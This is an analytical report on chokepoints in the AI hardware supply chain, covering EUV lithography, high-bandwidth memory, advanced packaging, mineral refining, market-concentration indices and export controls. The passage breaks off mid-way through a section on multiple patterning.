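# Chokepoints in the AI hardware supply chain and the overlap between civilian and military chip production

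## How an AI accelerator is made and what counts as a chokepoint

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of accelerators. Making one requires refined minerals, chemicals, a factory full of specialised machines, memory chips, a packaging plant and a server assembler. No region has the whole sequence, as the think tank interface notes, because firms specialise in particular steps. At some steps, a single firm or country supplies nearly everyone, and analysts call these steps chokepoints.

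Governments care about chokepoints because whoever controls one could in principle stop everything that depends on it. The United States restricts which AI chips and chipmaking machines may go to China through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Japan and the Netherlands use export controls to restrict machines as well. Many chips and materials are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and armed forces draw on factories that mainly serve civilian customers.

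This report uses "upstream" and "downstream" in the sense that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes from economics. Upstream means toward the raw materials, and downstream means toward the finished product and its users. A supplier is therefore upstream of its customers, and a quartz smelter is far upstream of a data centre. The steps between the smelter and the data centre are easiest to see by following one product, so this section follows Blackwell, the accelerator generation that Nvidia launched in 2024.

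### Materials and design

Silicon is abundant because smelters get it from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, but it is hard to purify. Wafer makers form the purified silicon into a bar, slice it into thin discs and polish them. These discs, called wafers, are usually 300 mm across, and Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan are major suppliers. Gallium, which is used in power and radar chips rather than in the accelerator's own processor, has no deposits of its own, so refiners recover traces of it from aluminium ores. Akimitsu argues that for both materials, a country's position depends on its processing plants rather than its geology. Dependence on a foreign refinery is therefore somewhat easier to fix than a lack of deposits, because a country can build its own refinery.

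A chip factory, or fab, also uses many gases and chemicals. Air Liquide of France and Air Products of the United States supply high-purity gases, while JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo of Japan are important suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating needed to print on silicon. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an OECD figure of up to 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. Most of them cost little, but a chipmaker has to test each new supplier's product at length to make sure it does not spoil the output. Because this process, called qualification, is slow, even a cheap chemical can hold up production.

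Nvidia, an American company, designs Blackwell but is "fabless", meaning it owns no fab. Foundries manufacture chips for other firms, while integrated manufacturers such as Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Some of Nvidia's largest customers now design accelerators too. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with partners such as Marvell.

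All of these designers need electronic design automation software, because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. The principal suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and the industry is strongest in the United States. Replacing the software is harder than buying another licence. Marciniak notes that design tools, libraries of ready-made circuits and the foundry's process specifications must work together, and a design team has to qualify the combination as a whole.

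The finished design becomes a set of photomasks, also called reticles. A mask is a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, and each layer needs at least one. Leading foundries make most of their advanced masks themselves.

### Inside the fab

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Blackwell's processors, mostly in Taiwan and now also in Arizona. It offers customers a choice of nodes, or generations of manufacturing process. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre N3, but the number no longer measures any part of the chip. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which nearly every major accelerator family moves to N3 in 2026, including Nvidia's Rubin, which succeeds Blackwell, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. These competitors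 would all depend on TSMC for manufacturing, so a buyer who switched from Nvidia to Google would not spread the risk at this step.

What happens to the wafer is a short cycle that the fab repeats many times. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes it for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist.
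2. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through or off the mask. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist, which changes chemically where the light lands.
3. The fab bakes and develops the wafer, washing away part of the resist, and then etches the exposed material with gases or chemical baths.
4. For some layers, a machine fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which is how transistors come about.
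5. The fab strips the remaining resist, cleans and inspects the wafer, and starts on the next layer.

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and all of them have to line up to within nanometres. Only the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. Sources differ on how many steps it takes to make a chip, presumably because there is no agreed way to count them. ASML gives "hundreds" on one page and "thousands" on another, while the OECD gives more than a thousand. Estimates of how long the process takes vary less, at three to four months.

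ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching, and the American firm KLA leads in inspection. A fab needs all of these types of machine, because none can do another's job. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts them at 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, with single machines ranging from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for EUV lithography. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy (2026)* stresses that cutting-edge production also takes specialised, hard-to-copy know-how to reach an economic yield.

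Yield is the share of chips that work. A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into individual rectangles called dies. A wafer of tiny chips can hold thousands of dies. Accelerator dies are very large, so a wafer of them holds only a few dozen. To work out how many wafers a given number of accelerators consumes, Epoch AI uses die size, dies per wafer and the yields of both manufacturing and packaging. In simplified form:

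wafers needed = (accelerators × dies per accelerator) ÷ (dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield)

To use invented round numbers, a wafer with room for 60 dies, 70 per cent of which work, gives 42 good dies. Blackwell uses two dies per accelerator, so the wafer yields 21 packages, or about 20 if 5 per cent fail in packaging. A million accelerators would then need about 50,000 wafers. If the logic yield were halved, they would need about 100,000, and the same machines would have to run twice as long. People who agree on how many machines a country owns can therefore still disagree widely about how many AI chips it can make.

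AI accelerators work alongside supporting chips that handle jobs such as power management and networking. Many of these are mature chips, which are made on older nodes. GlobalFoundries in the United States, UMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China are large producers of mature chips. Cars, industrial equipment and most weapons also rely on them, so the overlap between civilian and military chip production is much wider than the market for AI accelerators.

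### Memory, packaging and the server

Memory speed limits how fast an accelerator can run. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, rather than TSMC, in their own fabs and with their own order queues. By SemiAnalysis's figures, HBM takes roughly three times the wafer capacity of ordinary memory. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report by The Information that TSMC has begun drawing up plans for advanced memory chips at Nvidia's request. The request suggests that Nvidia is uncomfortable with its present choice of suppliers.

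Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a silicon layer with very dense wiring. The whole assembly is then mounted on a substrate, a baseboard from a supplier such as Ibiden of Japan. A Blackwell package joins two processor dies with eight HBM stacks, so one bad joint can waste many working chips.

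Claims of national self-sufficiency also tend to fail at packaging. Nvidia has advertised the Blackwell wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona as the start of an American supply chain, but the technology news site Tom's Hardware points out that every one of those dies still crosses the Pacific for packaging, and that nobody makes or packages HBM in the United States. GlobalFoundries has agreed to produce interposers in the United States under a $2 billion contract, with output due to ramp up in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. However, an interposer is only one component of the package, and joining the components is a separate step.

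Specialist firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States assemble and test the chips. Testing was once an afterthought but is becoming a constraint because newer chips take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long as Hopper, the previous generation, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long as Hopper.

Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and build servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the Taiwanese companies Hon Hai and Wistron among them. Nvidia also reports in the filing that lead times for some supplies have exceeded 12 months and that a shortage of any one component can block the sale of a finished product. Epoch AI's supply model allows 12 weeks for processor manufacture and 8 weeks for packaging and memory, so most of a 12-month wait is presumably spent in a queue.

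### A test for chokepoints

It would be easy to go back through that sequence and call nearly every step a chokepoint. Writers on the subject often do, and the word then means little more than "important". A stricter definition asks for three things at once:

1. Few suppliers provide the input, whether few means firms or countries.
2. Buyers have no substitute in useful time.
3. Some supplier or government is able to withhold it.

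A high market share establishes only the first condition. Akimitsu mainly measures concentration but repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. Marciniak adds factors that market share leaves out: switching costs, the time it takes to qualify a new supplier, buyers' stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity.

The third condition concerns withholding an input rather than overcharging for it. If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of a product's cost, tripling its price raises the product's cost by 0.2 per cent, which nobody downstream would notice. Without the input, however, the product cannot be made. Akimitsu concludes that the threat with cheap and essential inputs is losing access to them.

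EUV lithography meets all three criteria. ASML is the only company that sells the machines. They would take a long time to copy, since IAPS reports that ASML itself needed 17 years and €6 billion of research and development to bring the technology to market. The Dutch government has also already withheld them from China. Washington began pressing it to block sales in 2018, and it did so in 2019. According to IAPS, no EUV machines have ever reached China.

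The second condition holds only for a limited time, however. Reuters found that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Jacobs's summary of the investigation, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, reports that the prototype generated EUV light but had made no working chips, and that the official target for those was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A separate Chinese company, Langdao Silex, has since shown a light source with an output of about 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it needs another three to five years to reach the market, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Whether a substitute arrives in "useful time" depends on who is waiting and for what. These projects are too late for a Chinese chipmaker that wants to print wafers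 next year, but they might not be for a government planning for the mid-2030s. Even without EUV, China makes some AI chips on older DUV machines, in smaller numbers and at lower quality.

Server assembly is not a chokepoint by this test. Besides Hon Hai and Wistron, the assemblers include Quanta in Taiwan and Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro in the United States, and Nvidia describes its platforms as available from "virtually every major server maker". A customer refused by one assembler could usually take the order to a rival. The case is slightly weaker if one counts countries instead of firms, because so many of the contract manufacturers are Taiwanese. But their work is far easier to move than a fab's, and Nvidia is already expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America.

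Between these two are steps that are short of capacity even though no one is withholding anything. CoWoS packaging in 2026 is one such bottleneck, and money is a fairly effective remedy for it. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, which should add capacity in 2027 and 2028. Similar sums would not get a Chinese foundry an EUV machine. A step can be both a bottleneck and a chokepoint, and CoWoS may well be both because TSMC is so dominant, but the shortage is not evidence that it is a chokepoint.

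### Who is in danger and who has power

Even if a step qualifies as a chokepoint, two questions remain, whom it endangers and who can use it against others. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. An earthquake or a blockade, for example, could stop TSMC's fabs without any decision by Taiwan, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon would all be in serious trouble. It is far more doubtful that Taiwan could benefit from stopping the fabs on purpose, because its foundries depend on Dutch machines, American software and foreign customers. Marciniak calls this condition "asymmetric interdependence", meaning that some parties depend more than others but none is independent.

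With EUV the two answers differ in another way. An interruption at ASML would endanger TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well as any Chinese ambitions. The power to withhold machines lies more with the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, and the American government, which pressures the Dutch, than with ASML, which would normally rather sell. ASML also depends on its own suppliers, including the German firm Carl Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make and align. The idea that states can turn such dependence into political power is old. Akimitsu traces it to Albert Hirschman's 1945 work on trade and to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with jurisdiction over a central node in an economic network can cut off its adversaries.

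Settling both matters takes several kinds of evidence. Market shares bear on the first condition of the test and engineering studies on the second. Records of past disruptions show how quickly buyers actually found another source, which is often not what market shares or engineering studies would predict. Economic models and simulations can estimate what a supplier would gain or lose by withholding supply, and how much damage the loss of Taiwan's output would do. Legal texts establish what governments may block, while trade records and investigations show whether the blocked goods got through anyway. Estimates of Chinese chip production indicate what the controls have actually denied China. On the military side, procurement notices show what an army tries to buy, but they are weak evidence of what it has. Audits and dismantled weapons show where an army's chips came from, though finding a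 chip in a wrecked missile is weak evidence that the missile's maker could not have replaced it.

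## Market shares: how concentrated each step is

Of the three conditions for a chokepoint, the first, that few suppliers provide the input, is the easiest to check because market researchers publish shares for most of the chain. The shares come in awkward forms, though. One tracker gives only the leader's share and another lumps the top five together, and a list of a dozen cloud companies is hard to compare with a list of three memory makers. Economists usually compress such lists into the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares:

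HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives big suppliers disproportionate weight. One firm with 60 per cent of a market adds 3,600 to the index, while six firms with 10 per cent each add 600 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated; the previous threshold was 2,500.

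### High-bandwidth memory as a worked case

For the third quarter of 2025, according to the chip-industry journalist Lapedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, the tracker Counterpoint Research put SK hynix at 57 per cent of HBM sales, Samsung at 22 and Micron at 21. The index follows directly:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Akimitsu publishes exactly this figure for HBM, which is equivalent to a market of about 2.4 equal-sized firms. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) has since revised that quarter's shares slightly, to 56, 23 and 21 per cent, which would give 4,106, but its fourth-quarter shares are again 57, 22 and 21 per cent.

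The market has changed more than the revision has. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 per cent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). The concentration index was about 3,900, down from about 4,760 a year earlier. Samsung more than doubled its share over that year, so a buyer worried about trouble at SK hynix has a better alternative than before.

Competition between firms improved, but dependence on South Korea deepened. SK hynix and Samsung are both Korean, and their combined share rose over the same year from 79 per cent to about 83. If one counts countries instead of firms, the concentration index rose from roughly 6,700 to 7,200. Which measure matters depends on whether a buyer is worried about a fire at one company or a war on the peninsula.

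### Akimitsu's comparison of the whole chain

Akimitsu's study, from August 2026, applies the same index to everything from AI models to minerals. The shares come from commercial trackers, industry bodies and the US Geological Survey (USGS), with a public dashboard holding the data and code, and all values are as of July 2026. These are the main results for the hardware chain, with cloud services for comparison:

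| Step | Leading share | HHI | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | firm |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | firm |
| HBM | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | firm |
| Silicon metal | 87% (China) | 7,590 | country |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | firm |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | country |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | firm |

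The numbers follow three conventions. When a source groups small suppliers as "others", Akimitsu counts them in the market total but does not square their combined share, which amounts to assuming that they are all tiny. If the listed suppliers add up to more than the published world total, Akimitsu uses their sum as the total, so that no share can exceed 100 per cent. If two editions of the USGS data give different figures for the same year, Akimitsu uses the later edition.

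The first convention makes each index a lower bound, though usually one close to the true value. Contract chipmaking, for which Akimitsu gives no firm-level index, is one test of this. Counterpoint Research put TSMC at 73 per cent of foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, Samsung at 7, SMIC at 5, UMC at 4, GlobalFoundries at 3 and others at 7. The named firms' shares give an index of 5,428, and treating "others" as a single company would add only 49.

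Errors in the leader's share matter far more. The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90 per cent share, because the tracker TrendForce supplied only TSMC's figure. If the true share were 80 per cent, the index would be around 6,400. The processing scores for cobalt, rare earths and graphite are also the leader's share squared. Akimitsu labels each figure with one of four tiers of reliability. Gallium is "measured", because there are official statistics for it by country. A mineral's production index is "derived" from measured parts. Cobalt refining is "modeled", since it rests on an industry body's estimate, and cloud is a "proxy", because it uses revenue in place of computing capacity, which no one reports.

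Akimitsu interprets the results as showing that concentration is modest near the final user and rises toward the raw inputs. The extremes support that reading, but the evidence in between is weaker. Copper mining is about as far upstream as one can go, yet it scores 1,206, below cloud services. Several important steps have no index. Five firms hold 70 per cent of the chipmaking tool market, and five hold 90 per cent of the silicon wafer market. If the five firms in each market were equal in size, those steps would score only about 980 and 1,620. The firms are surely not equal, so the real scores are higher, but the published shares don't show by how much.

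The index also rises from cloud services to gallium partly because the count switches from firms to countries. Merging all of a country's firms into one supplier can only raise the index, as it did for HBM. By Akimitsu's own figures, developers of leading AI models score around 500 when counted by firm and over 5,000 when counted by country. Packaging and EUV, which are counted by firm here, are concentrated by either count.

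### Mines and refineries

Akimitsu's most useful result about minerals concerns where in their production the concentration arises. For each mineral with figures at every stage, the index rises from the ore in the ground to the mine, and again from the mine to the refinery:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
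| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

"Reserves" here means ore that a mine could extract profitably at current prices, so reserves grow when prices rise. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths and produces almost none of either.

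Refineries don't have to be near the ore, but it is hard to build new ones elsewhere for several reasons. Banks won't lend to a new refinery until it has a supply of ore and committed buyers. The incumbent can cut prices until the newcomer gives up. Refiners' costs also fall with experience, and Chinese firms have had two decades of it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared. Each exit made commercial sense, and the companies had no reason to account for the security value of staying open. The world produces only about 909 tonnes of gallium a year, so a couple of large new plants could probably lower the price enough to hurt their own profits.

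These four minerals are an odd sample for a report on chips, however, because Akimitsu classes all of them as inputs to power supply and data-centre construction. There is no separate refining index for the minerals classed as inputs to chips, which are gallium, silicon metal and tungsten. Gallium and silicon fit the explanation, since producing them is itself a form of processing, but they cannot confirm the pattern. The silicon figure also covers ordinary smelted metal, which needs several more purification steps before it can be made into wafers.

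Gallium output could grow without new mines or refineries. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate stage of aluminium production, and throw away nearly all the gallium dissolved in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate by Frenzel and colleagues that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production if plants added recovery equipment. The outlook for other materials is less encouraging. For example, switching to synthetic graphite may not reduce a buyer's dependence on China, which makes 91 to 94 per cent of the battery-grade synthetic material, a larger share than it has of graphite mining.

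### Price rises and lost supply

A high index suggests that a supplier could raise its price. Whether anyone downstream would care depends on how much of the product's cost the input accounts for. Call the unit cost of a chip C, the input's price p and the quantity used per chip x. The input's cost share is then

θ = p × x ÷ C

If p rises slightly, the cost of the chip rises by x times the increase. The manufacturer may adjust its recipe a little, but if it was already minimising costs, the savings from doing so are negligible for a small price change. In percentage terms the result is

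percentage change in C = θ × percentage change in p

The elasticity of unit cost with respect to an input's price is the percentage change in unit cost divided by the percentage change in the input's price. It equals the input's share of unit cost. For large price rises, this formula gives an upper limit on the increase in unit cost, because the manufacturer will then use less of the input.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a Blackwell accelerator. HBM costs $2,900, or 45 per cent of the $6,400 total, advanced packaging costs $1,100 and the logic dies cost $900. A 10 per cent rise in the price of HBM therefore adds 4.5 per cent to the cost of the accelerator, and the same rise in the price of logic dies adds 1.4 per cent. If a hypothetical material accounted for one dollar of the total, a hundredfold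 increase in its price would add about 1.5 per cent.

This is why Akimitsu warns about losing access to cheap inputs. Gallium is one such input, and China has restricted its export since 2023.

If a supplier cuts output by half, the price rises until some users stop buying. Chipmakers spend very little on the material, so they can outbid nearly all other users, and chip production would be among the last things to stop. A partial shortage is therefore much less threatening than a complete one, but a country with 99 per cent of production can cause a nearly complete shortage, at least until other refineries open.

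Memory is an exception to this argument because it is expensive as well as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 per cent of component spending on accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. Buyers of HBM therefore have to worry about both price and supply. The market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, grew 385 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint. No memory maker can increase its output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of that growth must have come from higher prices.

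### The less famous machines

Akimitsu's table groups chipmaking tools into one market. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a public data project that draws on research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides them into much narrower markets, some of which are nearly as concentrated as EUV.

According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, American firms had 90 per cent of the market for rapid thermal processing machines, which heat a wafer very briefly to alter or repair the material on it. Fabs need this process at several points in production. Japanese firms had 84 per cent of the market for tube furnaces, which heat wafers in batches to grow films or diffuse other elements into the silicon. They also had 96 per cent of the market for "tracks", which coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. An Austrian company, EV Group, supplied 83 per cent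 of the tools that align and bond wafers. Advanced photomasks came from Japan (53 per cent), the United States (40 per cent) and Taiwan (7 per cent), though these are presumably shares of sales, which exclude the masks that foundries make for themselves.

These shares are old. Lin dated the data to around 2021, but most of it is from 2019, according to the Observatory's own log. The 90 per cent figure for rapid thermal processing was probably too high even then, because Lin counted Mattson Technology as an American supplier. Mattson operates in the United States, but a Beijing investment company bought it in 2016. The Observatory now counts it as Chinese because it assigns firms to the country of their ultimate parent.

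In July 2025 the Observatory moved most of its data to 2024. CSET analysed the new shares and found that Chinese suppliers had gained in most categories:

| Type of machine | Leading countries, 2024 | China's gain since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | almost none |
| Physical vapour deposition | US 86%, China 10% | 9 points |
| Chemical vapour deposition | US 78%, China 7% | 6 points |
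| Dry etching | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 9 points |
| Dry stripping (removing used photoresist) | China 35%, Japan 35% | 17 points |
| Testing of simple chips | China 69%, US 16% | 24 points |

China also gained eight percentage points in tube furnaces, so Japan's share is probably now below 84 per cent. China has gained less in the more difficult steps. It had under 1 per cent of the market in atomic layer deposition, which deposits films one atomic layer at a time and is essential for the most advanced chips.

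The trend has continued since 2024. The top Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by an average of 30.5 per cent in 2025, against 9.3 per cent for their largest foreign competitors, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026). Chinese firms may finally be starting to gain share in low-end lithography. CSET found that the Chinese firm SMEE had only 4 per cent of the market for i-line machines, an old type used for less advanced chips, but TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* now reports that SMEE is displacing foreign i-line machines commercially. For lithography as a whole, Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) still describes China as dependent on foreign suppliers.

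The fine-grained data also include concentrated markets that give the leading country little power. Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer-handling robots, but the Observatory rated the technology as relatively simple, and firms in five other countries, including China, already made it. The dry stripping market is worth only $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching, and its shares moved by 17 percentage points in five years. China's 69 per cent share of the market for simple test machines would give Beijing little leverage for similar reasons.

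Akimitsu anticipates this objection, arguing that concentration is misleading when a market is defined so broadly that it includes products buyers cannot substitute for one another. The study's markets, on this argument, are narrow steps with few or no substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. That seems right for EUV, but wafer robots are a narrow step too. As a general defence the argument is circular, because it assumes that each step lacks substitutes, which market shares cannot confirm.

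### Boundaries and disagreements

The definition of the market can change measured concentration more than any shift in trade. The Dutch and Japanese shares of all lithography in 2024 give a concentration index of about 6,500 by country. For immersion machines alone, where Lin gave Nikon of Japan 9 per cent and ASML the rest, the index is about 8,400. For EUV machines, the only relevant market for a fab printing the finest layers, it is 10,000.

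Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies 86 per cent of AI accelerators. Epoch AI, which counts computing power instead of sales and includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, puts Nvidia's share at just over 60 per cent. The lower figure is more current and a better measure of who controls the world's AI computing, though the higher one is closer to what buyers face on the open market.

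Design software is probably the most misleading entry in Akimitsu's table. Its index of 2,030 is barely above the American threshold, yet in Lin's older data American firms had 96 per cent of the market, which would give an index of more than 9,200 if calculated by country. The 96 per cent looks too high, because one of the three main suppliers belongs to Siemens, a German company. Even so, competition among the three suppliers is little help to a Chinese chip designer who has lost access to American software.

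National shares are counted in two ways. The USGS assigns a mineral to the country where a plant produces it, while the Observatory assigns a machine to the country of the seller's parent company, wherever the factory is. Counting by location is better for judging what an earthquake or a blockade would stop, and counting by parent company is better for judging which government could order a company not to sell. TSMC's factory in Arizona is American by location and Taiwanese by parent company. Akimitsu's figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge chipmaking comes from a 2021 CSET report, published before that factory opened, and Taiwan's share by location has presumably fallen a little since then.

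Market trackers disagree slightly on shares, but the differences barely change measured concentration. For example, they disagreed on who led the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2025. The Korea Times' *SK hynix maintains lead in global DRAM market in Q3* (2025) cites Omdia's shares of 34.1 per cent for SK hynix and 33.7 for Samsung, whereas SemiMedia's *AI-driven demand propels Samsung's DRAM recovery* (2025) cites ChinaFlashMarket's 34.8 per cent for Samsung and 34.4 for SK hynix. The three largest firms' shares give a concentration index of about 2,960 with one tracker's figures and 2,900 with the other's. Counterpoint puts TSMC's foundry share for the second quarter of 2026 at 73 per cent and TrendForce puts it at 72.5, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports.

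### What the shares leave out

Seller concentration does not show which step is short of capacity. TSMC dominates both leading-edge logic and advanced packaging, so a concentration index would be similar for the two. But Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, by value, and only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. An accelerator designer who needed more logic dies could in principle have outbid phone makers for them, but there were almost no buyers outside the four to outbid for CoWoS packaging and HBM. The memory makers' power over these designers may also be limited, because they sell nearly all their HBM to four customers and have reason to keep them happy.

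Market totals also don't separate out the parts inside a finished machine. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* lists the tools and materials that a fab buys, but it has no level for the parts inside the tools. Carl Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, therefore has no share of the lithography market. ASML's revenue includes the mirrors' value, and the whole machine counts toward the Netherlands' share. A sole supplier of a laser part or a vacuum valve would be missing too, even if every fab in the world depended on it.

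## Engineering evidence: how hard each step is to replace

Nobody has copied ASML's EUV machine, and its parts largely explain why. Its mirrors come only from Carl Zeiss, and the laser that drives its light source comes only from Trumpf, another German firm. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, builds the light source. Engineering evidence about such parts helps show whether the second condition for a chokepoint is met, that buyers have no substitute in useful time.

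### How an EUV machine makes its light

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and no lamp or ordinary laser produces it at useful power. In ASML's source, a nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects and sends to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine.

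Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70 per cent of the light at best. The light bounces at least ten times before it reaches the wafer, so at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, arrives. A weak source therefore makes printing very slow. A little hydrogen in the chamber keeps tin off the collecting mirror. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald (*Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*) that controlling particles and hydrogen takes decades of accumulated know-how.

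ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion developing EUV, according to IAPS, and source power is a good measure of its progress. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts at the intermediate focus in 2007. Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts in 2012 and about 40 watts in 2013. The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* that ASML's customers have used 250-watt sources for mass production since 2018, and ASML is now aiming for 1,000 watts.

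The 15-watt figure for Langdao Silex's source makes it look closer to ASML's position between 2007 and 2012 than it is, because Langdao appears to measure the light at the plasma, before the collecting mirror loses any, whereas ASML measures it at the intermediate focus. Langdao says that its 1,000-watt laser turns slightly over 2 per cent of its energy into EUV light. At 2 per cent, a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 12,500 watts even if the collector lost nothing. Langdao exhibited the source in Shanghai without switching it on, so the only evidence for its figures is the company's own statements.

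The most advanced complete machine reported in China is still the Shenzhen prototype, which had made no working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025. The team dismantled older ASML machines for parts and bought components from used ASML, Nikon and Canon tools, often at auction, according to Jacobs. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Changchun got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, though the system was less accurate than Zeiss's. Engineers can use salvaged parts to show a design works, but China can't build a fleet of machines from them. ASML's machine has hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, by Soha's count.

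Ahn thinks China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but is unlikely to develop one for mass production within a decade, and points out that Nikon and Canon never did. Their failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had to justify the expense to shareholders and had no finished machine to take apart. Still, Epoch AI also expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030, so Chinese fabs will probably have to do without EUV for the rest of the decade.

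### The resolution limit

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a dense row, so half-pitch is roughly the width of a single line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the light and the photoresist. It cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure, and 0.28 is already very demanding. With 0.28, the two methods give:

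- DUV immersion: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = 11.5 nm

Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. EUV mirrors have a much smaller numerical aperture, but the light's wavelength is 14 times shorter, which more than makes up for it. The smallest pitch is about 80 nm for DUV immersion and about 23 nm for EUV. Fabs usually use EUV at somewhat larger pitches because random variation in the light and the resist causes defects near the limit.

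### Printing the same layer several times

The most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, has wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm, although SMIC has no EUV machine. It gets there by using DUV light to print a coarse pattern and then multiplying the lines. In self-aligned double patterning, the fab:

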